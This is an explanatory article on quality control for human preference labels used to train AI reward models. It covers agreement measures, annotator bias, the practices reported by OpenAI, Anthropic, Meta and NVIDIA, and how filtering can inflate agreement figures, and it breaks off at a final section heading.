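# Quality assurance for human preference annotation

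## How preference labels are made, checked and used

In human preference annotation, people compare two AI responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. AI developers buy these judgements in bulk, often through vendors that recruit and manage the annotators, and use them to train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the technique into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, it collects human preferences and uses them to train a reward model, which can score any response. Finally, it adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. With this method, the annotators' judgements affect the assistant only through the reward model.

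Developers ask for comparisons because people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject. But people get tired, misread answers, share bad habits and differ in what they like. Vendors and developers therefore check the work using methods such as test questions with known answers, repeated items and second readers.

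### From the annotator's screen to a label

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, and each chose the better response or called a tie, rating any winner as slightly or significantly better. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response went through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it comes down to personal preference.

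Rating scales vary between projects. One common design has five points, with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points, so annotators had no midpoint and had to favor one response. In HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, annotators score each response separately from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores serves as the preference.

Most of the detail in annotators' graded answers is lost before training. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces each answer to a binary label, chosen or rejected. When several annotators judge the same pair, their labels are usually combined by majority vote, so a three-to-one split looks the same as a unanimous verdict.

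The labels arrive in batches, typically once a week. Lambert gives an example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000 over six weeks. The first weeks go mostly to calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones.

### What the reward model learns from a pair

To turn two scores into a prediction about an annotator, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things by paired comparison:

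P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The formula is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If the reward model gives the long necklace answer 1.5 and the short one 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73, a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the long answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 also give 73%.

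Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose the long answer, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose the short one, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the training step raises the short answer's score and lowers the long answer's. The calculation is the same for a label the annotator entered by accident.

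*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this formula, including that one number can express the quality of a response and that annotators have no individual effect on the labels. Real data often violate both. The second assumption matters most for quality control. The formula has no term for the person who gave the label, so if half the annotators habitually favour long answers, the reward model can fit those labels only by scoring long answers higher. How much a wrong label distorts the scores depends on whether the errors are random or systematic.

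### How developers test a reward model

The easiest test to run is accuracy on held-out pairs. The developer sets some labelled pairs aside and counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the annotator chose. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that three of them matched the human choice 71.0%, 75.6% and 81.2% of the time, in order of size, on an in-house set of human-labelled pairs. But the held-out labels often come from the same pool of annotators as the training data, and then a habit the annotators share counts as correct in both.

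A public benchmark tests a reward model against an answer key made elsewhere. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response among four, so random guessing earns 25%. The team determined which responses were correct by methods suited to each area, such as small checking programs for precise instructions and a majority vote followed by manual checks for mathematics. In their 2025 ranking, the largest of those three Skywork models came first with an average score of 84.1.

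Developers want a better assistant, but a reward model with a higher benchmark score does not always produce one. Malik and colleagues tested two uses of a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses (16 in their test) and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark score and the quality of the picked responses had a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train an assistant with proximal policy optimization, a standard RLHF algorithm. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced assistants of about the same quality, and some high scorers did badly, especially those whose training had started from a different language model than the assistant's. *R-Align* (2026) reports a similar result for generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of giving only a number. The correlation between their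 label accuracy and the quality of the resulting assistant was between 0.22 and 0.38 on three benchmarks.

Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". A quality control that raises accuracy by two points may well leave the assistant no better, particularly if the reward model was already decent. Accuracy is still much closer to the goal than the figure most labelling projects track.

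### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Measuring agreement between annotators requires no reward model or answer key, only two people who label the same items. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Most of those who managed projects tried to reach high agreement. They acknowledged that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but felt that outsiders would not accept their data without it.

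Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. Its flaw is that two people who choose at random still match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the definition that James (2026) gives in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each kept their overall habits, such as choosing the left response 60% of the time, but ignored the pair being compared. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

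Take two annotators who label the same 100 pairs, and count their answers by the side of the screen they chose:

| | Second annotator: left | Second annotator: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: left | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| First annotator: right | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Two annotators label the same 100 pairs. Both choose left on 36 pairs and both choose right on another 36, so raw agreement is 0.72. Each chooses left half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 (both left) plus 0.5 × 0.5 (both right), or 0.50. Kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44.

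If each of these pairs set a new model's response against an old model's, with the sides shuffled, the same answers can be counted by model. In this example, both annotators preferred the new model on 68 pairs and the old one on 4, and they split on the remaining 28, 14 each way. Raw agreement is still 0.72, but each annotator now chooses "new" 82% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.705 and kappa drops to 0.05. Kappa falls when one answer dominates because two people with the same strong leaning would match most of the time without reading the responses, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. The judgements are identical under both counts, so a buyer learns very little from a kappa without knowing how the vendor counted.

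Projects with graded labels often weight kappa quadratically, so that the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the distance between the labels. On a five-point scale, a gap of one step counts as 1, and a gap of four steps, from "A much better" to "B much better", counts as 16. On this measure, Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which are low by common rules of thumb. *Quality Control Features*, the manual for the annotation tool Potato, rates Krippendorff's alpha (a related measure that handles many annotators and missing answers) as poor below 0.33 and good only from 0.8. But James warns that no such threshold is generally accepted, and there is a particular reason to distrust these thresholds for preferences.

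### Why two annotators differ

Two annotators might mark different winners in the necklace pair because of a random slip, a systematic error or a difference in taste. In a random slip, one of them may have skipped a line or hit the wrong key, and would choose differently on another day. A systematic error leans the same way every time. For example, an annotator may mistake length for thoroughness and prefer the longer response to almost any question, even when the extra words add nothing. If both read carefully but one likes a full answer and the other a short one, they differ in taste and neither has made an error.

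An agreement rate alone does not show whether annotators are making random mistakes, have different preferences, or are using the same shortcut. Two annotators who each independently mislabel a random 10% of pairs will agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Two annotators who make no mistakes but have different preferences on 18% of pairs will also agree on 82%. Two annotators who always choose the longer response will agree on 100%, although neither has judged quality.

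Differences in taste appear to explain much of the disagreement over preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone saw at most a slight difference. They then read samples of these divided pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and unclear prompts in about a fifth of each. Mistakes in the responses, which one annotator may catch and another miss, played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes from the texts, and the kappa for agreement between them was a little under 0.6, so the shares are approximate, but the broad result would hold even if they were off by a good deal. Reward models trained in the standard way predicted about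 as clear a winner on divided pairs as on pairs where the annotators agreed.

Systematic error is harder to see because it can raise agreement. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, generated responses that varied in assertiveness and found that this skewed annotators' judgements of how many factual errors a response contained. Annotators who share that bias will agree with one another. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe an older case from television research. A UCLA team worked hard to reach high agreement on how violent programmes were, and succeeded with a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

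Whether an annotator's preference is an error or a matter of taste depends on what the developer wanted. For example, favoring long answers is an error if the developer asked for concise ones, but it is hard to call it an error if the developer gave no guidance on length.

Having the same annotator label a pair twice helps somewhat, because a careless annotator should often contradict the earlier answer, while one with a settled taste should repeat it. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) built a scheme on this idea in *Consistency is Key*. Under the scheme, annotators who agree with themselves but not with each other probably hold different views, and those who do neither probably face an ambiguous item or are working badly. In a test, 16 annotators labelled 200 text items twice, two weeks apart, and repeated their own answer only 74% of the time. That rate may not carry over to preference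 pairs, because the items came from tasks such as spotting offensive language and were ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The scheme failed the test, since the patterns of agreement did not match what expert readers judged to be the causes of disagreement. It also cannot detect a shared bias, such as always favouring the longer response, because annotators with that bias agree with themselves and with each other, which the scheme counts as good quality.

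Individual annotators can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reversed order. Every repeat rating fell within one point of the original, a fairly loose standard, yet alpha between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning.

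### The controls, in the order in which they act

Each control is meant to address a particular fault. The order below is approximate because, on a long project, the vendor audits one batch while annotators label the next.

| Stage | Control | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Screening test | People who lack the skill or knowledge for the task |
| Before | Calibration session: annotators label the same pairs and compare reasons | Different readings of the guidelines |
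| During | Attention check: an item that openly tells the annotator which answer to give | People who click without reading |
| During | Gold item: a pair with an answer fixed in advance, unmarked among normal work | Carelessness and misunderstanding of the guidelines |
| During | Hidden duplicate: a pair that returns without notice | Random slips and unstable judgement |
| During | Agreement tracking | Annotators who drift away from the rest, and unclear guidelines |
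| After | Spot audit: an expert or reviewer checks a random sample of finished labels | Errors in ordinary work that the planted tests missed |
| After | Reviewer: a person who checks, corrects or rejects labels | Single wrong labels, before they reach training |
| After | Adjudication: a further person or a discussion settles a disagreement | Wrong labels among the pairs that divide annotators |
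| After | Removal of weak annotators, sometimes with their past work | Persistent sources of bad labels |
| After | Filtering of pairs | Labels that look unreliable, whoever gave them |

Annotation software can run several quality checks automatically. In an example set-up in the manual for Potato, an annotation tool, an attention check appears every ten items. The software warns annotators after two failures and blocks them after five. It also inserts a gold item every twenty items, without telling annotators whether they answered correctly. After ten gold items, it flags anyone who got less than 70% correct.

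Someone has to decide the correct answer to each gold item, which limits the errors these items can catch. The annotation tool Potato can turn an ordinary item into a gold item once three annotators have agreed on it. Its developers exclude automated annotators from that vote because, they argue, tools with a common source make the same mistakes and would add them to the answer key. Human annotators share habits too. If three who favour length agree on the longer of two answers, the next annotator fails the test for preferring the shorter one. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said it was particularly important that gold labels represent what the project is meant to measure.

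Which remedy can work also depends on the cause of the disagreement. Harvey and colleagues recommend retraining or removing annotators who ignore the instructions, and rewriting the instructions when they leave the answer open. They cite research on managers who took low agreement as proof of bad work and refused to pay many annotators, when the items were probably ambiguous.

Nearly every control in the table can raise agreement. Annotators who learn in a calibration session that their colleagues reward long answers will match those colleagues more often, and a project that drops the pairs its annotators disagree on will show a higher kappa on the rest. These controls may improve the labels or only make them more alike, so it matters whether each one changes what the reward model learns or only the agreement figure. Testing this directly requires training two reward models on the same budget,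 one with the control and one without, and comparing them on pairs whose labels were not produced using the control.

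## What AI developers report about their own quality control

In their own papers, AI developers rarely compare a reward model trained with quality controls to one trained without them. They list the controls, which they applied together, and often give an agreement rate. The most detailed accounts come from OpenAI and Anthropic and date from 2019 to 2022. In most of these projects, the researchers who set the task also labelled some of the pairs, so they could report how often annotators agreed with the researchers as well as with each other.

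### OpenAI's first project and its copied summaries

OpenAI at first left quality control to a vendor, Scale AI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Scale AI's freelancers chose the best of four responses to each prompt.

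Scale first taught the task to a few trusted annotators, who labelled a large set of items. Items that several of them agreed on became gold items, which Scale mixed into the freelancers' ordinary work to test them. Scale kept an estimate of each freelancer's reliability, adjusted their share of gold items accordingly, and removed those who did badly. But the gold responses all came from the original language model, so the gold items began to look different from the ordinary ones as training changed how the model wrote.

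To measure agreement, the team gave 5% of queries to five annotators each, and two researchers labelled a sample of 100 of these queries. On Reddit summaries, two researchers chose the same response 61% of the time, two annotators 46%, and a researcher and an annotator 38%. Random choice would give 25%. These figures come from the appendix, whereas the main text gives 46% as the rate between researchers and annotators. In the appendix figures, the annotators matched each other more often than they matched the researchers, which could be chance in so small a sample or could reflect a habit the annotators shared.

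The trained model's behavior gives some reason to suspect that annotators shared a habit of favoring copied text. The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. On Reddit posts, annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases, and preferred the post's first three sentences to human-written summaries in 97%. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were checking mainly for copying, since that is a fast way to make sure a summary is accurate.

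The annotators had some reason to reward copying. The researchers judged 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But the researchers had wanted good summaries, and they described a mismatch between that aim and what the annotators had judged. Scale's gold items could not have exposed this mismatch if the trusted annotators also rewarded copying.

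Speed made quality control harder. The team retrained its reward model while labels were still arriving, so by the time Scale identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels might already have gone into training. Testing also added so much labeling that, on a short project, the answers to test questions and the discarded work of weak annotators could easily outnumber the labels the reward model needed.

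An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped this scale partly because annotators could pass the tests without reading much if most good answers got a 7 or an 8.

### Closer contact with annotators

In 2020, OpenAI took over much of the quality control itself. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), annotators compared two summaries of a Reddit post at a time. OpenAI collected the labels in large batches and retrained the reward model between batches.

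The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few annotators, and then wrote instructions for everyone else. New annotators did paid training on a shared set of pairs. For some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or agreed too little with the researchers did not continue.

During the main work, 10% to 20% of each annotator's pairs came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare annotators and show them where they differed. The researchers also occasionally labelled pairs themselves, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. They dismissed the weakest annotators. They paid annotators by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing.

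Two further controls are less common. Before comparing two summaries, annotators wrote down their interpretation of each without having read the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. Most batches also included the same kind of comparison, between a summary from an early model and one written by a person. The rate at which annotators preferred the early model's summary stayed roughly constant over the months, whereas a shift would probably have meant that their standards were drifting.

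Stiennon and colleagues report that, on the pairs researchers had labelled most often, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across all the training data, they estimate that annotators and researchers agreed 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest.

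Researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons with each other, and at most 80% of the time when they hadn't. Discussion may have improved their judgements or only made them more similar.

The team collected only one label for most pairs because it wanted to label as many pairs as possible. When three people labelled the same pair, the majority answer matched the researchers' answer 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label.

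Stiennon and colleagues also removed labels that looked weak and found that the reward model's accuracy generally fell. Labels that annotators had given with low confidence helped the model less than confident ones, but it still did better with them than without them. Leaving out annotators with poor agreement rates did not help either.

This remark is only a few lines in an appendix, without figures. It also concerns people who had already passed the training and had not been dismissed, so it is little guide to what would have happened if OpenAI had hired anyone who applied. Still, a filter that would very likely have raised agreement either failed to improve the reward model or made it worse.

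OpenAI's next summarising project, on whole books, added a form of review. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that a second annotator often gave detailed feedback on a finished task, and the first annotator could reply.

### InstructGPT and its unscreened annotators

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the same methods from summaries to almost anything a user might ask. They hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields up to 36 preference pairs.

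The researchers put most of their effort into choosing annotators. Applicants flagged sensitive texts and ranked responses, and the researchers compared both with their own answers. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tests and a grade of 6 on the third, but they treated these thresholds as flexible and used their judgement to make the final choice. Those they hired went through onboarding, worked from detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

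OpenAI's screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, to see whether people who had produced no training data would like the model as well. The second group liked the model at about the same rate as the first. Its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, which exceeds the screened group's rate by more than the stated margins of error.

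A buyer who ranked the two groups by agreement alone would have picked the untested group. This does not show that screening lowers quality. The first group was selected for spotting harmful content and for making judgements close to the researchers' own, neither of which requires annotators to agree with each other. The second group may also have had easier comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues then tested how much the reward model depended on which annotators supplied its training data. They split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The models predicted the choices of held-out annotators 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training groups. The gap of 2.8 percentage points suggests that the models learned mostly preferences the annotators shared.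 However, all the annotators had passed the same screening and read the same instructions, so this test would not have revealed a bias common to all of them.

OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers explain that the evaluation priorities were the ones they really cared about. An annotator could therefore follow the training instructions exactly, agree with every colleague, and still produce labels that were wrong by the evaluation's criteria.

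### Anthropic's lighter approach

Anthropic checked much less. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues recruited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers chatted with a model about anything they liked and chose the better of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful reply.

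Bai and colleagues identified the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and read samples of their conversations. They kept those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They didn't score anyone's labels. They banned a small number of workers who produced very poor data, and checked a further group from Upwork in a similarly light way. They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more intensive checks.

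Annotators could mark how strongly they preferred a reply. The team applied one filter to the labels, discarding every pair with the weakest mark, and counted the remaining pairs equally.

When the researchers later labelled about 320 pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Yet the largest reward model, trained on the workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This would make sense if many of the workers' errors were random, because the model learns patterns shared across tens of thousands of labels, and a random error in one label has little effect on those patterns.

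The reward model also did well on an independent test, choosing the intended answer in 86% of a set of comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Google researchers had reported an average human score of 75% on the same set. So a project with light checks and low agreement still produced a good reward model by the standards of the time. Bai and colleagues ran only one project, so their results don't show whether a stricter one would have produced a better model, or the same one at greater cost.

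The errors that remained look systematic. Workers often preferred replies with broken web links, since the researchers did not expect them to check facts. The reward model was confidently wrong three times on the independent test, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, which involved a question about US presidential elections, it preferred a fluent explanation with errors in the details to a reply that admitted not knowing. Anthropic's researchers had written the bad answer by hand, and it differed from anything in the training data, which may partly explain the failure. But more labels from people who do not check facts would be unlikely to fix the problem.

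### Comparing the agreement rates

The raw agreement rates are hard to compare because annotators chose among four responses in OpenAI's first project and between two in the others. The kappa formula puts the rates on roughly the same scale, assuming chance agreement of 25% for four options and 50% for two.

| Project | Who is compared | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Annotator and researcher | 38% | 0.17 |
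| | Two annotators | 46% | 0.28 |
| | Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotator and researcher | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two annotators | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened annotators | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two unscreened annotators | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Annotator and researcher | 63% | 0.26 |

Between 2019 and 2020, agreement between OpenAI's annotators and its researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54, while agreement among the researchers hardly changed. The training and closer contact probably changed how annotators judged, since easier comparisons alone should have raised agreement among the researchers too.

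It is unclear whether these labelling practices improved the reward model, because OpenAI made other changes too. It moved from a language model with 774 million parameters to models with up to 6.7 billion, replaced continuous data collection with batches, and altered the training algorithm. The new summaries did more than copy the source text, but any of these changes might be the reason. The effects of onboarding, feedback, hourly pay and dismissals can't be separated from one another either, because every annotator worked under all of them.

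Anthropic's low figure also has more than one possible explanation. Light checks are the obvious one, but the rates Stiennon and colleagues report for a single project range over 20 points depending on the annotator and the pair. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample of 320 was unusually hard, since the reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. No two of these companies' projects shared the same prompts, language model and test, so using the table to rank their quality controls would be guesswork.

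### Meta's larger projects

*Llama 2* (2023) describes more than 1.4 million preference pairs, which Meta collected in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared replies from two versions of the model, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta tested annotators before they joined and had a quality-assurance process for their work. The paper reports that annotators agreed more often on clearer pairs, but it gives no agreement rates for this comparison.

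They do show how the reward model fared on each kind of pair. On the helpfulness data, it matched the annotator's choice this often:

| Annotator's mark | Reward model matches the annotator |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 63.2% |

On the pairs that annotators found hardest to tell apart, the reward model did little better than chance. Dropping those pairs from the count would raise both measured accuracy and agreement without improving the model.

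Meta found a use for the marks that most developers throw away. It added a margin to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the reward model had to separate the two scores more widely when an annotator had called the difference large:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B − margin))

If the preferred response scores 1 point higher, as in the necklace example, a margin of 1 lowers the probability from 73% to 50% and raises the penalty from 0.31 to 0.69. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart. Meta's researchers found that this could make the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs where one response was clearly better. This is one of the few cases in these papers where a team changed how it handled the labels and checked the effect on the reward model.

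The researchers also observed that different vendors and platforms could lead to markedly different model performance. They give no figures, and the observation concerns example answers that annotators write for the first stage of training, so it is only weak evidence about preference pairs.

Meta's account was shorter a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference labels. Some annotators also edited the better response, which gave the reward model three ranked versions to learn from. For quality control, Meta reports analysing and evaluating the collected data, refining the prompts, and giving annotators "systematic, actionable feedback". It does not say in that passage how many labels failed the evaluation or what happened to them.

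### What developers disclose now

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to review the public documents behind six families of AI models. These were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The questions included how the company chose and trained annotators and whether it filtered their labels. Chalkidis found that developers mostly explain the format of the labelling task but say little about the annotators and leave out the details of filtering.

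OpenAI gave information about its annotators for InstructGPT, but Chalkidis found nothing further on how the company hired or prepared them in the documents for GPT-4 and its successors, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4, several outside platforms engage and manage the workers, whose tasks include choosing the preferred response. Google's reports on Gemini refer to the company's best practices for data work, but Chalkidis found nothing in them on the number of preference labels or on filtering. Less disclosure does not necessarily mean less checking, but outsiders have no way to find out how much checking these companies do.

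In 2026 Lambert still described collecting and processing preference data as the most opaque part of post-training. Companies normally keep their labelling instructions private. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions but later took them down, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. Very few open models come with both their human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Lambert's best examples are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

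Some labels now come from people whom developers cannot train or test. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that gold items and repeated questions do not suit this setting, since users bring their own questions and have no obligation to answer twice. They propose generating the two answers with a stronger and a weaker model, then estimating each user's attention from how often they prefer the stronger model's answer. Someone who clicks at random will choose each model about half the time, but so will an attentive user who happens to favour the weaker model's style.

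Papers that introduce a dataset usually give a fuller account of how people made it. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) collected 591 papers that introduce text datasets of many kinds. They coded each for how its authors managed annotators, measured agreement, settled disagreements and validated the result. They judged the quality management good or excellent in most of the papers and subpar in 30%, and they found frequent mistakes in how agreement measures were used and error rates calculated. The grades are based on reported procedures, so a dataset could earn a high grade with controls that make no difference to a model trained on it.

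## How filtering raises agreement in published datasets

Most of the developers' papers give a single agreement rate for a whole project. For its HelpSteer datasets, NVIDIA reports kappa before and after several steps, and in one case it also trained reward models with and without part of the filter. These figures show how much of a high kappa can come from choosing which labels to keep.

### Tracking agreement by annotator, pair and week

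A project that gives the same pairs to several people can calculate the agreement rate for each annotator to see who often differs from colleagues, for each pair to see which comparisons divide people, and for each week to see whether the group's habits are changing.

An annotator's agreement rate measures only how often they match their colleagues, so a low rate may mean careless work, or it may mean that the majority is wrong. Suppose ten annotators judge pairs in which the longer response is worse. Eight habitually choose the longer one, and two follow the guidelines and choose the shorter. Each of the eight matches seven of nine colleagues (78%), while each of the two matches one of nine (11%). If the vendor dismisses the two lowest scorers, agreement on these pairs rises from 64% to 100%, even though every remaining label is wrong.

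A low agreement rate on one pair, among annotators who otherwise agree, suggests an unclear prompt, a gap in the guidelines or a matter of taste. A weekly agreement rate is harder to interpret because it can rise when annotators understand the task better, the new pairs are easier, the vendor has dismissed people, or everyone has found the same shortcut. Including the same kind of comparison in every batch, as OpenAI did for its summaries, at least rules out easier pairs as the cause.

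Tracking agreement doesn't affect the labels until someone acts on the results. Rewriting the guidelines or talking to an annotator can change later judgements. Deleting labels that disagree changes only which judgements remain, and it raises agreement regardless of their quality.

### Perfect agreement from coin flips

Suppose five annotators flip a coin for every preference pair instead of reading it. Any two of them match half the time, so kappa is 0. The project then keeps the three labels that agree best for each pair. With five labels and only two possible answers, at least three must be the same, so the three that remain always agree. Left and right each win about half the pairs, so chance agreement is still 0.5 and kappa is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1.

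The labels still contain no information about which response is better, so a reward model trained on them could do no better than give each response in a new pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

Better annotators produce the same perfect kappa. In the table below, annotators make mistakes independently, and the correct answer appears on the left in half of the comparisons.

| Each annotator is right | Kappa before selection | Kappa after selection | Final label is right |
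|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.04 | 1 | 68% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1 | 90% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1 | 99% |

Only the kappa computed before filtering distinguishes good annotators from those who choose at random. The final labels are better than the individual ones because of the majority vote, which a project could take without deleting any data.

### HelpSteer2: several changes at once

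In the first HelpSteer dataset, from 2023, one annotator scored each response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor annotated by about 1,000 people whom Scale AI recruited in the United States. At least three of them scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. If the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators scored the response.

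Agreement, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, rose in two stages:

| Attribute | At the start | After the first stage | After the final filter | Rise from the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | +0.085 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | +0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | +0.041 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | +0.011 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | +0.012 |

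The steps behind these figures differ in what they could do to the labels:

| Step | Could it improve anyone's judgement? | Does it select labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer guidelines for unusual cases | Yes | No |
| Keeping the three closest of up to five ratings | No | Yes |
| At least two human reviews of each rating | Perhaps, if annotators hear the result | Probably |
| Removing ratings by distrusted annotators or those who often disagreed | No | Yes |
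| Final filter: dropping prompts where helpfulness scores span more than 2 points | No | Yes |

The first four steps all fall within the first stage, and Wang and colleagues don't report a kappa for each, so the share of the gain that came from clearer guidelines is unknown. The guidelines may have contributed some of it, since the kappa for coherence more than doubled and one of the clarifications dealt with whether annotators should consider earlier turns of a conversation when scoring coherence.

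The second stage only selects data, using only the helpfulness ratings. As the table shows, it raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which follows helpfulness almost exactly in this dataset. Kappa rose by about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which have little to do with helpfulness.

Keeping the closest three ratings also weakens the final filter. Five scores on a scale from 0 to 4 span at most 4 points, so the middle score must be within 2 points of either the two scores below it or the two above it. If the vendor keeps the closest three helpfulness scores, a response with five scores therefore always meets the 2-point limit, even though these are the responses that divided the first three annotators most. The filter did remove about 10% of the samples, perhaps because some had lost ratings in review or because the vendor considered other attributes when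 choosing the three.

Across all stages, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of the annotations. They chose the 2-point limit as a compromise, acknowledging that annotators can differ because of taste as well as misunderstanding.

Agreement on this dataset looks high in its own paper, with a kappa of 0.791, but low in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, who compared annotators' preferences instead of their helpfulness scores and found a kappa of 0.389. This difference in measurement may explain part of the gap, but selection can easily produce a gap that large.

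### The reward-model result for HelpSteer2

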